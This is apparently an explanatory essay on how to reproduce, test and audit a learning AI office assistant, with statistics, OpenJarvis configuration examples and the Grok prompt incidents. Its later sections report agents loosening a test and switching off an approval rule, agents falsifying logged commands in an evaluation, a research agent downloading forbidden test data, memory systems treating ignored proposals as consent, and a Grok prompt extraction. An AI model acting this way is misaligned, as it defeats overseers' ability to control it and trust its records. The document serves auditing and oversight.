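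For a real assistant, the owner can apply the replay method described earlier to tool responses only. The model generates new output, but the software answers its tool calls from the recording. This restores what the assistant saw in September and keeps the re-run from sending anyone a second email.

The method works until the new run makes a call that the old one did not. If the assistant searched for "Miller fee" in September and searches for "Miller invoice" in December, the recording contains no result for the new search. If each call had a 90% chance of matching, only about 53% of runs with six calls would match the recording throughout. When a call doesn't match, the software should stop and note where the runs diverged. If it silently queried the live mailbox instead, the assistant would be working with a mixture of September and December data.

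A saved copy of the mailbox is better than recordings because it supports searches that nobody made the first time. But it needs more storage and holds a great deal of confidential mail. For outside services that the firm cannot copy, recordings are the only option.

Recordings also allow a more targeted test. If the trace contains the last request sent to the model before it wrote the disputed reply, the owner can send that request again 100 times and count how many replies include the other client's fee. Every attempt starts from the same instructions, messages and search results, so the earlier steps can't vary. If 30 replies include the fee, the set-up clearly makes the mistake likely. A count of zero doesn't rule the mistake out. After 20 clean replies, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, and the owner would need about 300 clean replies to lower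 that limit to 1%. Even at a 1% rate, an assistant that answers thousands of messages a year would make the mistake quite often.

### How large a difference counts

For a broader check, the owner can give the original and rebuilt assistants the same test tasks and compare their scores. Suppose the original solved 29 of 50 tasks (58%) in September and the rebuilt one solves 25 (50%). The rebuilt assistant appears to do worse, by eight percentage points.

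The standard error shows how much the difference would typically vary by chance. If the results of the two runs are independent, it is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 50 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 50) ≈ 0.099,

or 9.9 points. The observed drop is smaller than one standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends about 19.5 points either side of it, from a rise of 11.5 points to a fall of 27.5. The test therefore gives no good evidence that anything changed, but it leaves room for a very large change.

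A larger test would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 58% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks in each run has to be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.08² ≈ 605.

Few small firms have 605 realistic test messages. They can get more from the ones they have by comparing the runs task by task. The calculation above treats the two runs as if they had used unrelated tasks, so it includes the chance that one set was harder. When both assistants face the same tasks, that source of error disappears, and only the tasks on which they disagree affect the difference. The results might look like this:

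| | Rebuilt assistant solved it | Rebuilt assistant failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Original solved it** | 23 | 6 |
| **Original failed** | 2 | 19 |

The totals are still 29 and 25, but the runs disagree on only eight tasks, split six to two. The standard error of the difference is now √(6 + 2 − 4²/50) / 50, or about 5.5 points. At this rate of disagreement, the owner would need about 190 tasks to detect an eight-point drop, less than a third as many as before. The 50-task result is still inconclusive, because if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either run, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time.

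Pairing helps most when some tasks are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The Oracle results suggest this is common. AutoGen with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 73.5% of single attempts on τ²-Bench. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all four attempts on only 29% of tasks (0.735^4). The actual figure was 52.6%, so it must have solved many tasks almost every time.

To use pairing, the owner has to save the result of every task. If she records only "29 of 50" in September, she can make only the weaker comparison. She should also save the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to grade some of their tests, and a hosted grader can change just as a hosted assistant can. If she has the old answers, she can grade both sets in December with the same grader.

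Pairing does not protect her from a fault that affects a whole run. If the provider had technical problems while the rebuilt assistant was working through its tasks, many results would get worse together, and both calculations would understate the uncertainty. Spreading the tasks over several days reduces that risk.

To show that the rebuilt assistant matches the original, the owner has to choose a margin in advance, such as five percentage points, and show that the plausible differences all lie within it. Failing to find a difference is not enough. If both assistants really solved 54% of tasks and she compared the runs without pairing them by task, she would need about 1,700 tasks per run for an 80% chance of passing a standard equivalence test. The score should also measure the behavior in dispute, because two assistants could solve the same number of tasks while only one of them asked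 for approval before writing about fees.

### A fault that more runs do not reveal

Averaging more runs reduces random error but not errors that every run shares. Saad-Falcon and colleagues averaged five runs for each configuration of OpenJarvis and for the cloud models they compared it with. They attribute some unexpectedly low cloud-model scores to incomplete tool integration in their test software, not to the models.

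The paper doesn't identify the affected scores. GPT 5.4's 33.3% on the web-search questions of GAIA is one plausible candidate, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.0% and even the small Qwen3.5-9B scored 35.0%. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the diagnosis, but the appendix describes only the number of runs and the measurements taken.

A specification file would not have exposed this kind of fault. It could list `web_search` as an enabled tool while the software between the model and the search service failed to pass on the results. Someone who rebuilt the configuration faithfully would probably rebuild the fault too, get the same low score, and take the matching scores as confirmation that the model was weak.

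The trace would be more useful, because it could show a search call that returned an error or nothing. The owner can also test each tool separately before she runs the whole assistant. For the mail tools, she could put a message with a known fee in a test folder, ask the assistant to find it, and check in the trace that the message text reached the model.

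## Keeping track of an assistant that learns and remembers

So far we have treated the September assistant as one fixed thing that the owner could or could not rebuild. But an assistant that learns may have changed between 1 September and 17 September, even if nobody edited its file.

A learning policy sets out how software may change the assistant: what data it may learn from, which parts it may alter, and what test a change must pass. It doesn't describe the resulting assistant. Two firms could load the same file in June and have assistants with different instructions by December, because their mail exposed different failures. In OpenJarvis, the policy can even determine which model answers. If the file leaves the model's name empty and sets the routing policy to `learned`, the software chooses a model based on the outcomes of earlier runs, and a later reader can't tell from the file alone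 which one it chose.

The on/off setting for learning can also be misleading. OpenJarvis learns from traces but doesn't record them by default, so an assistant whose file turns learning on without mentioning traces may never have learned anything. An assistant with `enabled = false` in the learning section can still store notes about its correspondents and use them in later replies.

### Fields, weights and memories

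Changes build up in three places, and each needs its own kind of record.

| What changes | Example | What the file shows | What to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields of the spec | A reworded instruction | The current text | Every version of the text |
| Model weights | Training on the firm's past replies | At most a path | The new weights and the name of the original model |
| Stored memories | A note that a client prefers phone calls | The type and location of the database | The contents |

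Fields are the easiest to track because they are text, and ordinary version-control software can store each version and show the differences.

Changes to weights usually come as an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the engine combines with the original model. The common method, LoRA, keeps a weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the engine computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* with an inner dimension of 16 contain 131,072 together, less than 1% as many. The firm can therefore keep every adapter it ever used, but each one is useless without the model it was trained on. OpenJarvis has a `checkpoint_path` field for the adapter's folder. If a later training run overwrites the files in that folder, the path stays the same, so the change doesn't show in the specification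 file.

Memories change most often, perhaps with every message, and no one reviews most of the changes.

### How spec search edits the file

OpenJarvis' most ambitious learning method, LLM-guided spec search, uses a large cloud model, called the teacher, to improve the set-up of a smaller local one. OpenJarvis' *LLM-Guided Spec Search*, a guide to the method, gives settings like these (the comments are new):

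```toml
[learning.spec_search]
enabled = true
teacher_model = "claude-opus-4-6"   # proposes the edits
autonomy_mode = "tiered"            # some edits wait for a person
max_regression = 0.01               # largest permitted loss elsewhere
benchmark_subsample_size = 50       # test tasks per check
```

A session has four steps. The teacher first reads traces of the assistant's work and groups failures that seem to share a cause into clusters. One cluster might contain questions the assistant got wrong because it never opened the calendar. According to OpenJarvis' *Learning & Distillation*, an earlier guide, the teacher must also re-run the local assistant on sample tasks, so that it bases its diagnosis on failures it can reproduce.

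The teacher then proposes edits to the model or its settings, the engine, the instructions and loop, or the tools and memory settings. One proposal can combine several of these. The software applies an edit and tests the new set-up on tasks held out for testing. It then keeps the edit or restores the previous version, and saves the result. The search ends when scores have not improved for five sessions or the budget runs out.

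The acceptance rule has two conditions. The score on the cluster that the edit targets must go up, and the score on every other cluster may fall by at most one percentage point. If *G*<sub>c</sub>(*S*) is the score of spec *S* on cluster *c*, an edit that turns *S* into *S′* must satisfy

*G*<sub>target</sub>(*S′*) > *G*<sub>target</sub>(*S*), and *G*<sub>c</sub>(*S′*) ≥ *G*<sub>c</sub>(*S*) − 0.01 for every other cluster *c*.

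Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted which parts of the spec the accepted edits changed when Claude Opus 4.6 taught Qwen3.5-9B. Between 16% and 44% of the edits concerned the model, depending on the benchmark, with the highest share on programming tasks. On PinchBench, whose calendar and email tasks come closest to office work, the model accounted for 18%, the instructions and loop for 41%, tools and memory settings for 29% and the engine for 12%. The paper calls the model's share "weight updates", but that category also includes switching to another model or changing the temperature, so the share that involved training may be lower. An auditor could therefore read most of what this assistant learned as changed lines in a file. The software logs both accepted and rejected edits, with their test results.

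Under the earlier guide's defaults, the software can add or remove a tool, change a tool's description or switch models without asking, provided the edit passes the test. Changes to the system prompt or agent type need the owner's approval. This is odd from an auditor's point of view, because a new tool that gives the assistant access to client records needs no approval, while a reworded greeting does. The teacher can't change which edits need approval, but the owner can, and the accounting firm would do well to require it for new tools.

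### Small losses that add up

The acceptance rule compares each edit with the current spec, so the permitted losses can accumulate. After *n* accepted edits aimed at other clusters, the rule guarantees only that

*G*<sub>c</sub>(*S*<sub>n</sub>) ≥ *G*<sub>c</sub>(*S*<sub>0</sub>) − 0.01*n*,

where *S*<sub>0</sub> is the original spec. Suppose the office assistant starts with 90% on questions of confidentiality, and twelve accepted edits improve its scheduling and tone. Confidentiality could stand at 78% with every test passed:

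| Accepted edits | Confidentiality score | Change from the previous version | Change from the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | | |
| 1 | 89% | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 86% | −1 | −4 |
| 12 | 78% | −1 | −12 |

This is the worst case, and an edit meant to change tone may just as easily leave confidentiality unchanged or improve it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report large gains from search on all eight benchmarks. But they searched separately for each benchmark, so the gains don't show whether a long search for better scheduling would harm something else.

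The owner could stop the slide by adding a second condition that no cluster may fall more than, say, three points below its score in the first version. The first three losses in the table would pass and the fourth would fail. A stricter condition would use the best score so far as the reference, which also protects improvements. Either one requires the owner to keep the first version and its test results. She also has to keep the original tasks, because OpenJarvis builds its test set from the assistant's own highly rated traces and adds to it over time. If the assistant scores 90% on the September tasks and 85% on the November tasks, it may have gotten worse, or the tasks may have gotten harder. She can tell which by running the first version on the November tasks, if she still has everything that made up that version.

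The published code also departs from the paper's rule in ways that affect what its records mean. OpenJarvis' *orchestrator*, the program that runs a session, compares every edit with scores taken when the session began. Losses therefore can't add up within one session, and the fall to 78% would take twelve sessions. The default schedule allows one session a night, so twelve would fit between 1 and 17 September.

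Comparing each edit with the session's opening scores can, however, let through an edit that makes the assistant worse. If one edit raises the overall score by four points and the next lowers it by three, the second can still pass because the assistant remains one point better than at the start, and it is recorded as a one-point gain. The code also doesn't pass the edit's target cluster to the test. OpenJarvis documents the test as setting a minimum overall improvement and a maximum loss for any cluster. That maximum defaults to five points in the code but is one point in the newer guide's settings. At five points per session, twelve sessions could lower the confidentiality score from 90% to 30%. An auditor therefore needs to know the maximum that was in force as well as the name of the method.

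The tests are also coarse. If 50 tasks are divided evenly among five clusters, each cluster has ten, and one failed task lowers its score by ten points. A tolerance of one point therefore allows no failures. Even so, an edit that spoils 5% of the firm's confidential replies has about a 60% chance of spoiling none of the ten in the sample (0.95<sup>10</sup>), so the real loss can exceed the measured one. If the owner never rated a reply about confidentiality, the test set may contain no such task.

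### The same history, different memories

A specification file records where an assistant's memories are stored but not what they contain. For example, an OpenJarvis file can name SQLite as the database and give its path, but the file would be the same whether the database was empty or held three months of notes on clients.

In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much those contents can differ. They wrote 50 conversation histories for ten invented people, each with 18 sessions over several months, and replayed them through Hermes Agent and OpenJarvis, each using its own memory system. In each history, the assistant proposes standing arrangements, such as accepting invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Some users agree, some agree only for certain people, and some ignore the offer and ask an unrelated question, such as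 how to get grass stains out of jeans. When an invitation arrives later, an assistant whose offer was ignored should ask before accepting it.

The researchers then read the stored memories:

| Agent and model | Ignored proposals that it stored | Stored ones recorded as fact or confirmed | Restrictions kept, among stored restricted agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Flash | 65% | 97% | 73% |
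| Hermes, DeepSeek-Flash | 22% | 86% | 59% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen3.8-Flash | 41% | 98% | 11% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek-Flash | 29% | 100% | 4% |

When the agents stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they nearly always recorded it as something the user wanted. With the Qwen model, turning memory on raised the rate at which the agents carried out ignored proposals by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis. Memory also helped by making the agents less likely to ask for confirmation that the user had already given.

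The histories were synthetic, and the set-up gave the agents many chances to form memories, so the percentages may differ in an ordinary office. Hermes reviewed its memory after every session, and the researchers switched on OpenJarvis' memory service, which is off by default. But the same conversations produced different memories when either the agent or the model changed, so nobody could work out the September memories from the specification file, even with all the old mail.

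The experiment is also a good guide to what an owner has to save. Hermes stored its memories in two text files, `USER.md` and `MEMORY.md`, in skill files, and in a searchable database of past sessions. OpenJarvis stored extracted facts in `memory_facts.jsonl`, which is separate from the `memory.db` that its configuration reference lists for stored documents. An owner who copied only the database named in her specification would have missed the facts. Chen and colleagues identify the exact build of each agent and the model that wrote the memories. They also kept the original conversations, which they needed to tell real agreements from invented ones.

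Suppose the office assistant offered on 8 September to base fee quotes on similar jobs, and the owner answered with a question about the printer. A note that reads "Owner wants fees quoted from similar jobs" would look like her instruction, and only the conversation would show that it wasn't. Chen and colleagues propose a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words prove it. They also propose a check before the agent acts. When they added both to one memory system, the Qwen agent's rate of unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8%.

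### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of the memories at one moment. Chen and colleagues took a snapshot after the 18 sessions and started every test from it, so that an action in one test could not affect the next. The owner should do the same before she re-runs anything, because even a test message may add a note to the memories.

If she copies the database while the assistant is writing to it, the copy may contain a half-made change. She can avoid this by briefly stopping the assistant or using the database's own backup function. A nightly snapshot would be enough for most purposes if the software also logged each new, changed or deleted note during the day. To recover the memories as they were at 10:40 on 17 September, she would load that morning's snapshot and apply the logged changes up to 10:40.

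The snapshot shows what the assistant had stored, which can be far more than what reached the model. Hagar divides memory into its contents, the selection of records for a given message, the way the software words them, and the route they take to the model. TRACE, Hagar's experimental program, logs all four. In A-Mem, a memory system that Chen and colleagues tested, the stored notes still showed whether the user had agreed in 94% of the cases examined. The retrieved notes never did, probably because a short "yes, do that" has few words in common with a later question about invoices. For the disputed reply, the owner therefore needs both the snapshot and the list of notes retrieved for that message.

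All three kinds of state also have to come from the same time. OpenJarvis keeps a version history of the specification file, the agent's prompts and the tool descriptions, and it can undo a learning session with one command. The guide doesn't list the memory database in that history. If the owner in December restored the instructions from 10 September, the assistant would run with September's instructions and December's memories, which it had never done before.

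### Privacy and requests to delete

Everything that helps an auditor reconstruct the assistant also keeps client information for longer. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include data needed for legal claims. A client who asked the accounting firm to delete her data might expect it to remove one note, but the assistant's learning system could have copied her message into many places:

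- the trace, and the folder in which spec search saves its diagnoses
- the test set, which it builds from real traces
- an example reply in the instructions, and every older version of those instructions
- the training data for an adapter, and perhaps the adapter's weights
- each snapshot of the memories

Deletion requests are especially hard to reconcile with the version history. OpenJarvis undoes an edit by adding a new version and keeping the old one, so if a prompt from September quotes a client's letter, the letter stays in the history after someone removes it from the current prompt. An auditor wants that record, but a deletion request may require the firm to erase it. The simplest precaution is to keep client text out of prompts and use invented examples. To remove a client's messages from an adapter, the firm would have to delete them from the training data and retrain the adapter,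 which is practical for a small one if the firm still has the rest of the data.

When the owner deletes a note, she can keep a line with its identifier, the date and the reason for deletion. She shouldn't keep a digest of the text, because someone could easily guess a detail such as a fee and check the guess against the digest.

Deleting snapshots on a schedule limits the problem but can destroy evidence. A firm that kept them for 30 days would have lost the one for 17 September before the client complained in December. A firm that hears about mistakes late might reasonably compromise by keeping snapshots for six months in separate encrypted storage, and keeping those from any disputed period for longer.

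Spec search also puts private data at risk, because the teacher that reads the traces is usually a cloud model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe a scanner that removes personal data and passwords before anything leaves the computer. Owners can also exclude whole conversations or data sources, and sources marked as sensitive are excluded by default. But such a scanner looks for recognisable patterns, and it might miss a sentence about what a client pays for her tax return. The firm could avoid sending anything out by using a larger local model as the teacher, though the edits would probably be somewhat worse.

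### Agents that edit their own limits

In spec search, a separate model proposes the edits and a fixed program tests them. Some coding agents are less restricted and write parts of their own instructions, tools and configuration while they work. Gertler and colleagues worry about "progressive envelope degradation", in which small changes add up to weaker checks. The envelope is the set of limits that a harness puts on a model. For example, the agent described earlier began by loosening a test and ended by switching off an approval rule.

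This resembles the slide from 90% to 78%, because both happen when a reviewer compares each version only with the one before. But limits on authority are harder to enforce with a score. An assistant that stops asking for approval will often complete more tasks, so a test that counts completed tasks may favor a change that an auditor would object to. OpenJarvis' acceptance test measures task performance, and none of its documented conditions limits how much the assistant is allowed to do.

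Gertler and colleagues argue from a constructed example and one partial real case, so it is still unknown how often agents weaken their limits in this way. But the precautions take little effort. The owner can list which parts of the set-up may change and which may not, and enforce the second list with file permissions that the assistant can't override. She can also keep a plain list of everything the assistant may do without asking, and compare it with the first version every month. A new entry such as "May search all past invoices" would stand out in that comparison, even if the edit that introduced it was small.

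The record of changes has to come from software that the agent can't edit. Gertler and colleagues cite, as a partial case, OpenAI's evaluation incident of July 2026, in which agents shared ways to make a logged command differ from the one they ran. Investigators found such falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the recorded changes compared with the configuration observed by an independent program.

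### A change history for the office assistant

A useful history gives every version a number and names its parent, the version it was made from. It also records who proposed the change, who approved it, the evidence for it, when the version was in force, and whether someone later reversed it. Suppose the accounting firm had used spec search from the start and kept this record:

| Version | Parent | Change | Proposer | Approver | Evidence | In force |
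|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | First set-up | Owner | Owner | 37 of 50 test tasks | 1 Sept, 09:00 |
| 2 | 1 | New tool that searches past invoices | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automatic rule | 39 of 50 | 9 Sept, 03:40 |
| 3 | 2 | Instruction to answer fee questions from similar invoices | Claude Opus 4.6 | Owner | 40 of 50 | 15 Sept, 08:30 |
| 4 | 3 | Instructions of version 2 restored | Owner | Owner | A draft with a wrong amount | 21 Sept, 10:00 |

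Version 3, which was in force on 17 September, differs from version 2 by one harmless-looking sentence. Unlike version 1, it has a tool that can read every client's invoices and an instruction to use those invoices when someone asks about a fee. The tool and the instruction together could plausibly explain the disputed reply, and the owner could test this by sending the client's message to all three versions. The history also helps assign responsibility, since it shows that she approved the instruction herself, on the basis of one additional task out of 50, but that nobody looked at the tool before it went into use.

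OpenJarvis already produces much of this. Its version-control system stores the text, parent and time of each change, and its session records contain the event that started the session, the teacher's plan, the scores, and the version before and after. It refuses to apply edits while the owner has changes that she hasn't saved to the history, which encourages her to record those too. The part of the software that archives old agent files is less helpful, because it lists each version's number, location and modification time but not who proposed or approved it.

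The evidence column needs the most care. If nobody has connected a scoring function, OpenJarvis' session program accepts edits without testing them and marks them "applied", just like tested edits. Only an empty score in the record distinguishes them. The program also leaves the field for each edit's effect on individual clusters empty, so an auditor has to compare the scores from before and after the whole session. The number of tasks scored matters as well as the percentage. OpenJarvis' developers once found that a damaged trace database made most test runs fail with an error. The scoring program dropped those runs, so a few successes produced a very high accuracy.

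The times in the last column should come from the running assistant. An edit saved at 03:40 has no effect until the assistant loads it, and the settings recorded at the start of each run show when that happened.

The assistant's memory changes too often for every change to have its own row, so each row can instead point to a snapshot of the memory taken when that row's version came into force. When the owner restored the old instructions on 21 September, any note that the assistant had written under version 3, such as "quote fees from similar jobs", was still in its memory. She could have found the notes to check by comparing the snapshots from 15 and 21 September.

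## Checking the file against what the assistant did

A good change history shows which instructions and tools the office assistant had on 17 September, but not whether it followed the instructions or what it did with the tools. To find out, an auditor has to compare the specification file with records of the run, then check those records against evidence the assistant couldn't have written.

### The order of work

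For the disputed reply, the audit has five steps:

1. Obtain the declared configuration, which means the text of the file in force on 17 September and of any prompt files it refers to. Write down what the assistant should have done with the client's message.
2. Establish the effective configuration from the record made at the start of the run, and list every setting that differs from the file.
3. Read the trace, from the arrival of the client's message to the sending of the reply.
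4. Compare both with evidence from outside the assistant, such as the client's copy of the reply, the mail company's delivery log and the model provider's bill.
5. Explain each mismatch, or note that the evidence doesn't allow an explanation.

The first step includes a prediction because instructions are often vague. For example, the assistant is allowed to send "routine" replies by itself, and an auditor who has already seen the reply about fees will find it hard to judge fairly whether it counts as routine.

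Asking the assistant about its own settings is a poor substitute for the first two steps. In July 2025 a user got Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's chatbot, to print what looked like its system prompt. The programmer Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the chatbot might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a search, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

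A mismatch doesn't always mean the assistant misbehaved. Suppose the file names a local model, but the provider's bill includes a request at 10:41. Perhaps the local engine crashed and the assistant used its fallback. Or suppose the trace contains one sent message and the mail company's log contains two. The mail software may have retried after a delay, or the trace may be incomplete. The auditor can check each explanation by looking for other evidence of it, such as an engine error just before 10:41.

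### What one line in the file proves

Suppose the September file contained these two lines, in a simplified format:

```toml
search_invoices = "ask"    # the software waits for the owner's approval
instructions = "Never mention one client's fee to another client."
```

The first line is a permission rule. When the model requests an invoice search, the harness holds the request until the owner answers, whatever the model writes. If the rule was in force and working on 17 September, the assistant couldn't have searched the invoices without her approval. If she approved no search, the auditor can rule out the invoice tool as the source of the other client's fee and look at old mail and memory notes instead.

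The second line is text for the model to read. If it also appears in the recorded request, it proves that the owner wanted fees kept confidential and that the model received the instruction. It doesn't prove that the assistant kept them confidential, because a model can disregard an instruction.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a system disobeyed an instruction. The system, a group of agents that carries out scientific research on a computer, was developing a way to predict the effects of protein mutations. It downloaded data that the researchers had reserved for the final test, although they had told it not to. Someone who had only the original instruction would have had no reason to suspect the download. The researchers restored an earlier saved state, blocked the web addresses, isolated the system's files more strictly and reran the later work.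 A further audit found no further access to the test data.

Even a rule that the software enforces proves little if the assistant could get the same information another way. The invoice rule, for example, doesn't cover a fee in an old email. Sandbox limits can have similar gaps. In an example based on Claude Code's documentation, Gertler and colleagues describe a sandbox for shell commands and ask for separate entries on the limits for file tools and remote services.

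The auditor should also test whether the rule works. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends two tests for an approval rule. The first checks that the software stops before the action has any effect. The second simulates an approval and a refusal, and checks that the software responds correctly to each. The auditor can run both on a copy of the assistant with a dummy mailbox.

The same paper says the trace should record every action that the model proposes, along with the software's decision to allow it, hold it for approval or deny it. Denied requests show an auditor that the model proposed a forbidden action, even though it was never carried out. The approval record should also include what the owner was shown. If she clicked "approve" beside a summary that read "Reply to client about fees", her click doesn't prove that she saw the amount.

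### Where to write the records

The log of a run, like the record of changes, needs to be out of the assistant's reach. Gertler and colleagues also want it to be append-only, so that programs can add entries but not alter or delete them. The accounting firm could get close to this by sending each entry immediately to a second computer that the assistant's tools can't reach.

An append-only log preserves false entries as well as true ones. The investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident found that some of the agents' execution records were partly inaccurate.

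Gertler and colleagues therefore want software to record a change at the point where it takes effect. If the owner turned on approval for invoice searches at 09:00, but the program that checks permissions loaded the rule only at a noon restart, that program's log would show that the rule was still off when the reply went out at 10:41.

The recorder should record its identity and the initial settings when it starts. If it numbers its entries, a jump from 210 to 212 shows that an entry is missing. Numbering can't reveal a change that nobody recorded, so the firm still needs the independent settings check described earlier.

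The log should note any known gap. If the recorder stopped working from 10:30 to 10:50, an auditor who didn't know this could conclude from the lack of tool calls that the assistant had done nothing then. Gertler and colleagues also want the record to list any parts of the system that can't be observed, such as the code on a remote mail server.

For the disputed reply, the best evidence is probably the mail company's delivery log together with the client's copy of the message, because neither the assistant nor the owner could have altered them. They don't show where the fee came from, so the auditor also needs the trace.

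### What complete traces add

Besides the prompts, requests and memory retrieval described earlier, Hagar's experimental program TRACE logs every tool call, every edit to a memory note and every change to the files in the agent's working folder.

With a log like this, the auditor could search for where the other client's fee first appears, which might be in an invoice search result, an old email or a memory note. If the fee doesn't appear anywhere before the reply, the model may have made up a figure that happened to match.

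Hagar's logger is an extension to the harness that the agent isn't told about. This makes the agent less likely to behave differently because of the logging, but it protects the log less than Gertler and colleagues ask for, since the agent could still damage the log without being told about it. That risk was small in Hagar's main experiment because the agent had only two tools, and both just returned stored search results and articles.

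The design of that experiment is also useful for testing explanations. Each of its 2,700 trials with a memory note was matched with a trial that had no note but used the same model, question and order of search results. The owner could likewise send the recorded request many times with the note "quote fees from similar jobs" and many times without it. If the other client's fee appears much more often with the note, the note is a likely cause.

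The test would have to use the model that wrote the original reply. In Hagar's experiment, the three OpenAI models never cited the articles with false or conspiratorial claims, so a test on one of them would have shown no effect from the media-distrust note, even though the note affected Claude Opus 5.5.

### Agents that audit agents

A long run can leave more text than anyone will read. Queen and colleagues mention millions of lines of logs and code for a research project. Their system saves a checkpoint for each task it gives to an agent, with the question, the agent's report and any code. A separate *audit agent* searches these checkpoints on a human user's behalf. It can find the analysis behind a claim, explain why the system ran it, or run it again.

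To test this, the researchers took 50 claims from each of three research systems that had built programs to classify variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, a rival called Kosmos, and an ordinary coding agent running in a loop. They altered 25 of each system's 50 claims to exaggerate the results, and repeated this with five different selections. An AI auditor then had to find the altered claims and cite evidence against them from the trace.

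Each auditor's score is its F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the score for DiscoveryAgent was 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. If the auditor never flagged a true claim, it found about 23 of the 25 altered claims with the trace and about 4 with only the report. Scores without a trace were also low for Kosmos (0.135) and the coding agent (0.315).

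Auditors did less well with the traces of the other two systems, mainly because the evidence was harder to find. In the claims from Kosmos, the researchers changed the coverage of one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Three of six auditors missed this because the data summary only pointed to the output with the true figure. In the coding agent's work, the researchers removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The accounting firm can avoid this problem by giving each incoming message an identifier and attaching that identifier to the settings, notes, tool results and approvals for the reply.

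In a second experiment, Queen and colleagues inserted errors into a paper about the protein work and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | Checkpoints and audit agent as well |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
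| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but each group had only four people, and the second group got two kinds of help at once. The traces might have been much less useful to a person reading them alone. The second group's 19 findings that matched no inserted error could be real mistakes in the paper or false alarms. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error and withdrew it after the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it. Someone therefore still has to check what an audit agent finds.

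In another project, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, which put unrelated genes together and undermined the conclusion of that round. A specification file would not have shown this, because DiscoveryAgent chose the method during the run.

The reviewers who had only the paper and the code were in roughly the position of an auditor with a specification file, who knows how the system works but not what it did. But neither this experiment nor any other study cited here compares auditors who have a specification file with auditors who don't, so how much the file helps an audit is still a matter of argument.

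### What outsiders could check about Grok

The public rarely sees traces, but some companies publish part of the declared configuration. xAI began doing this after 14 May 2025, when Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X.

VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review of prompt changes. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted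 that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

Publishing the prompt did little to settle what had happened in May. Outsiders had no official copy of the earlier prompt to compare with the new one, and VentureBeat reported that xAI hadn't said exactly what the change was or how it got through the approval process. Grok told a user that a "rogue employee" had altered its prompt, but a chatbot's answer isn't evidence of who edited its settings.

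Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. In a statement quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update to other code on 7 July had brought a set of old instructions back into use for 16 hours. One of the lines that xAI blamed told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of the published prompts and found that the line wasn't there, so someone checking the public file throughout those 16 hours would have missed it.

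The file was more useful a week later, when xAI changed Grok's prompt. The company had found that Grok, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI thought. Willison (2025) could link to the exact line xAI had added to tell Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis". Anyone could then ask Grok the same questions and check whether the new line worked.

Even an up-to-date public file can leave out part of what the model receives. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, the Grok files are templates, so software must fill in their blanks before each request. Anthropic publishes the prompts of its Claude apps, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) cites a report by Willison that the published prompts omit the descriptions of some tools. The institute also said that xAI regularly published its prompts. But Willison (2026) wrote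 in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems, so xAI may have stopped.

AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* defends publishing prompts as part of a right to know what an AI is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* objects that a prompt shows what the developers intend but only weakly guarantees what the model will do. Both points seem right, but the July incident showed that the public text wasn't always the text in use, which is a more basic problem. Willison suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. That would prevent careless omissions, but the public would still need a recorded request, or an inspector with access to one, to confirm that the model received the published text.

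### Stating what the right result was

A client can also have good reason to complain when an audit finds no mismatch. Suppose the September instructions told the assistant to answer questions about fees from similar invoices, and it searched the invoices, found another client's fee and quoted it. The file, the settings and the trace all match, and nothing in them shows that the reply was wrong.

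*Agentic Behavior Engineering* argues that this calls for a separate document, a behaviour contract. The contract describes a situation, the evidence the agent needs, the acceptable outcomes and what the agent must never do. It also sets out when the agent should ask for clarification, decline to answer or pass the matter to a person. Each rule has a permanent identifier so that tests and traces can refer to it. The contract contains no tool names, prompts or other settings, so engineers can rebuild the agent without rewriting the rules it has to meet.

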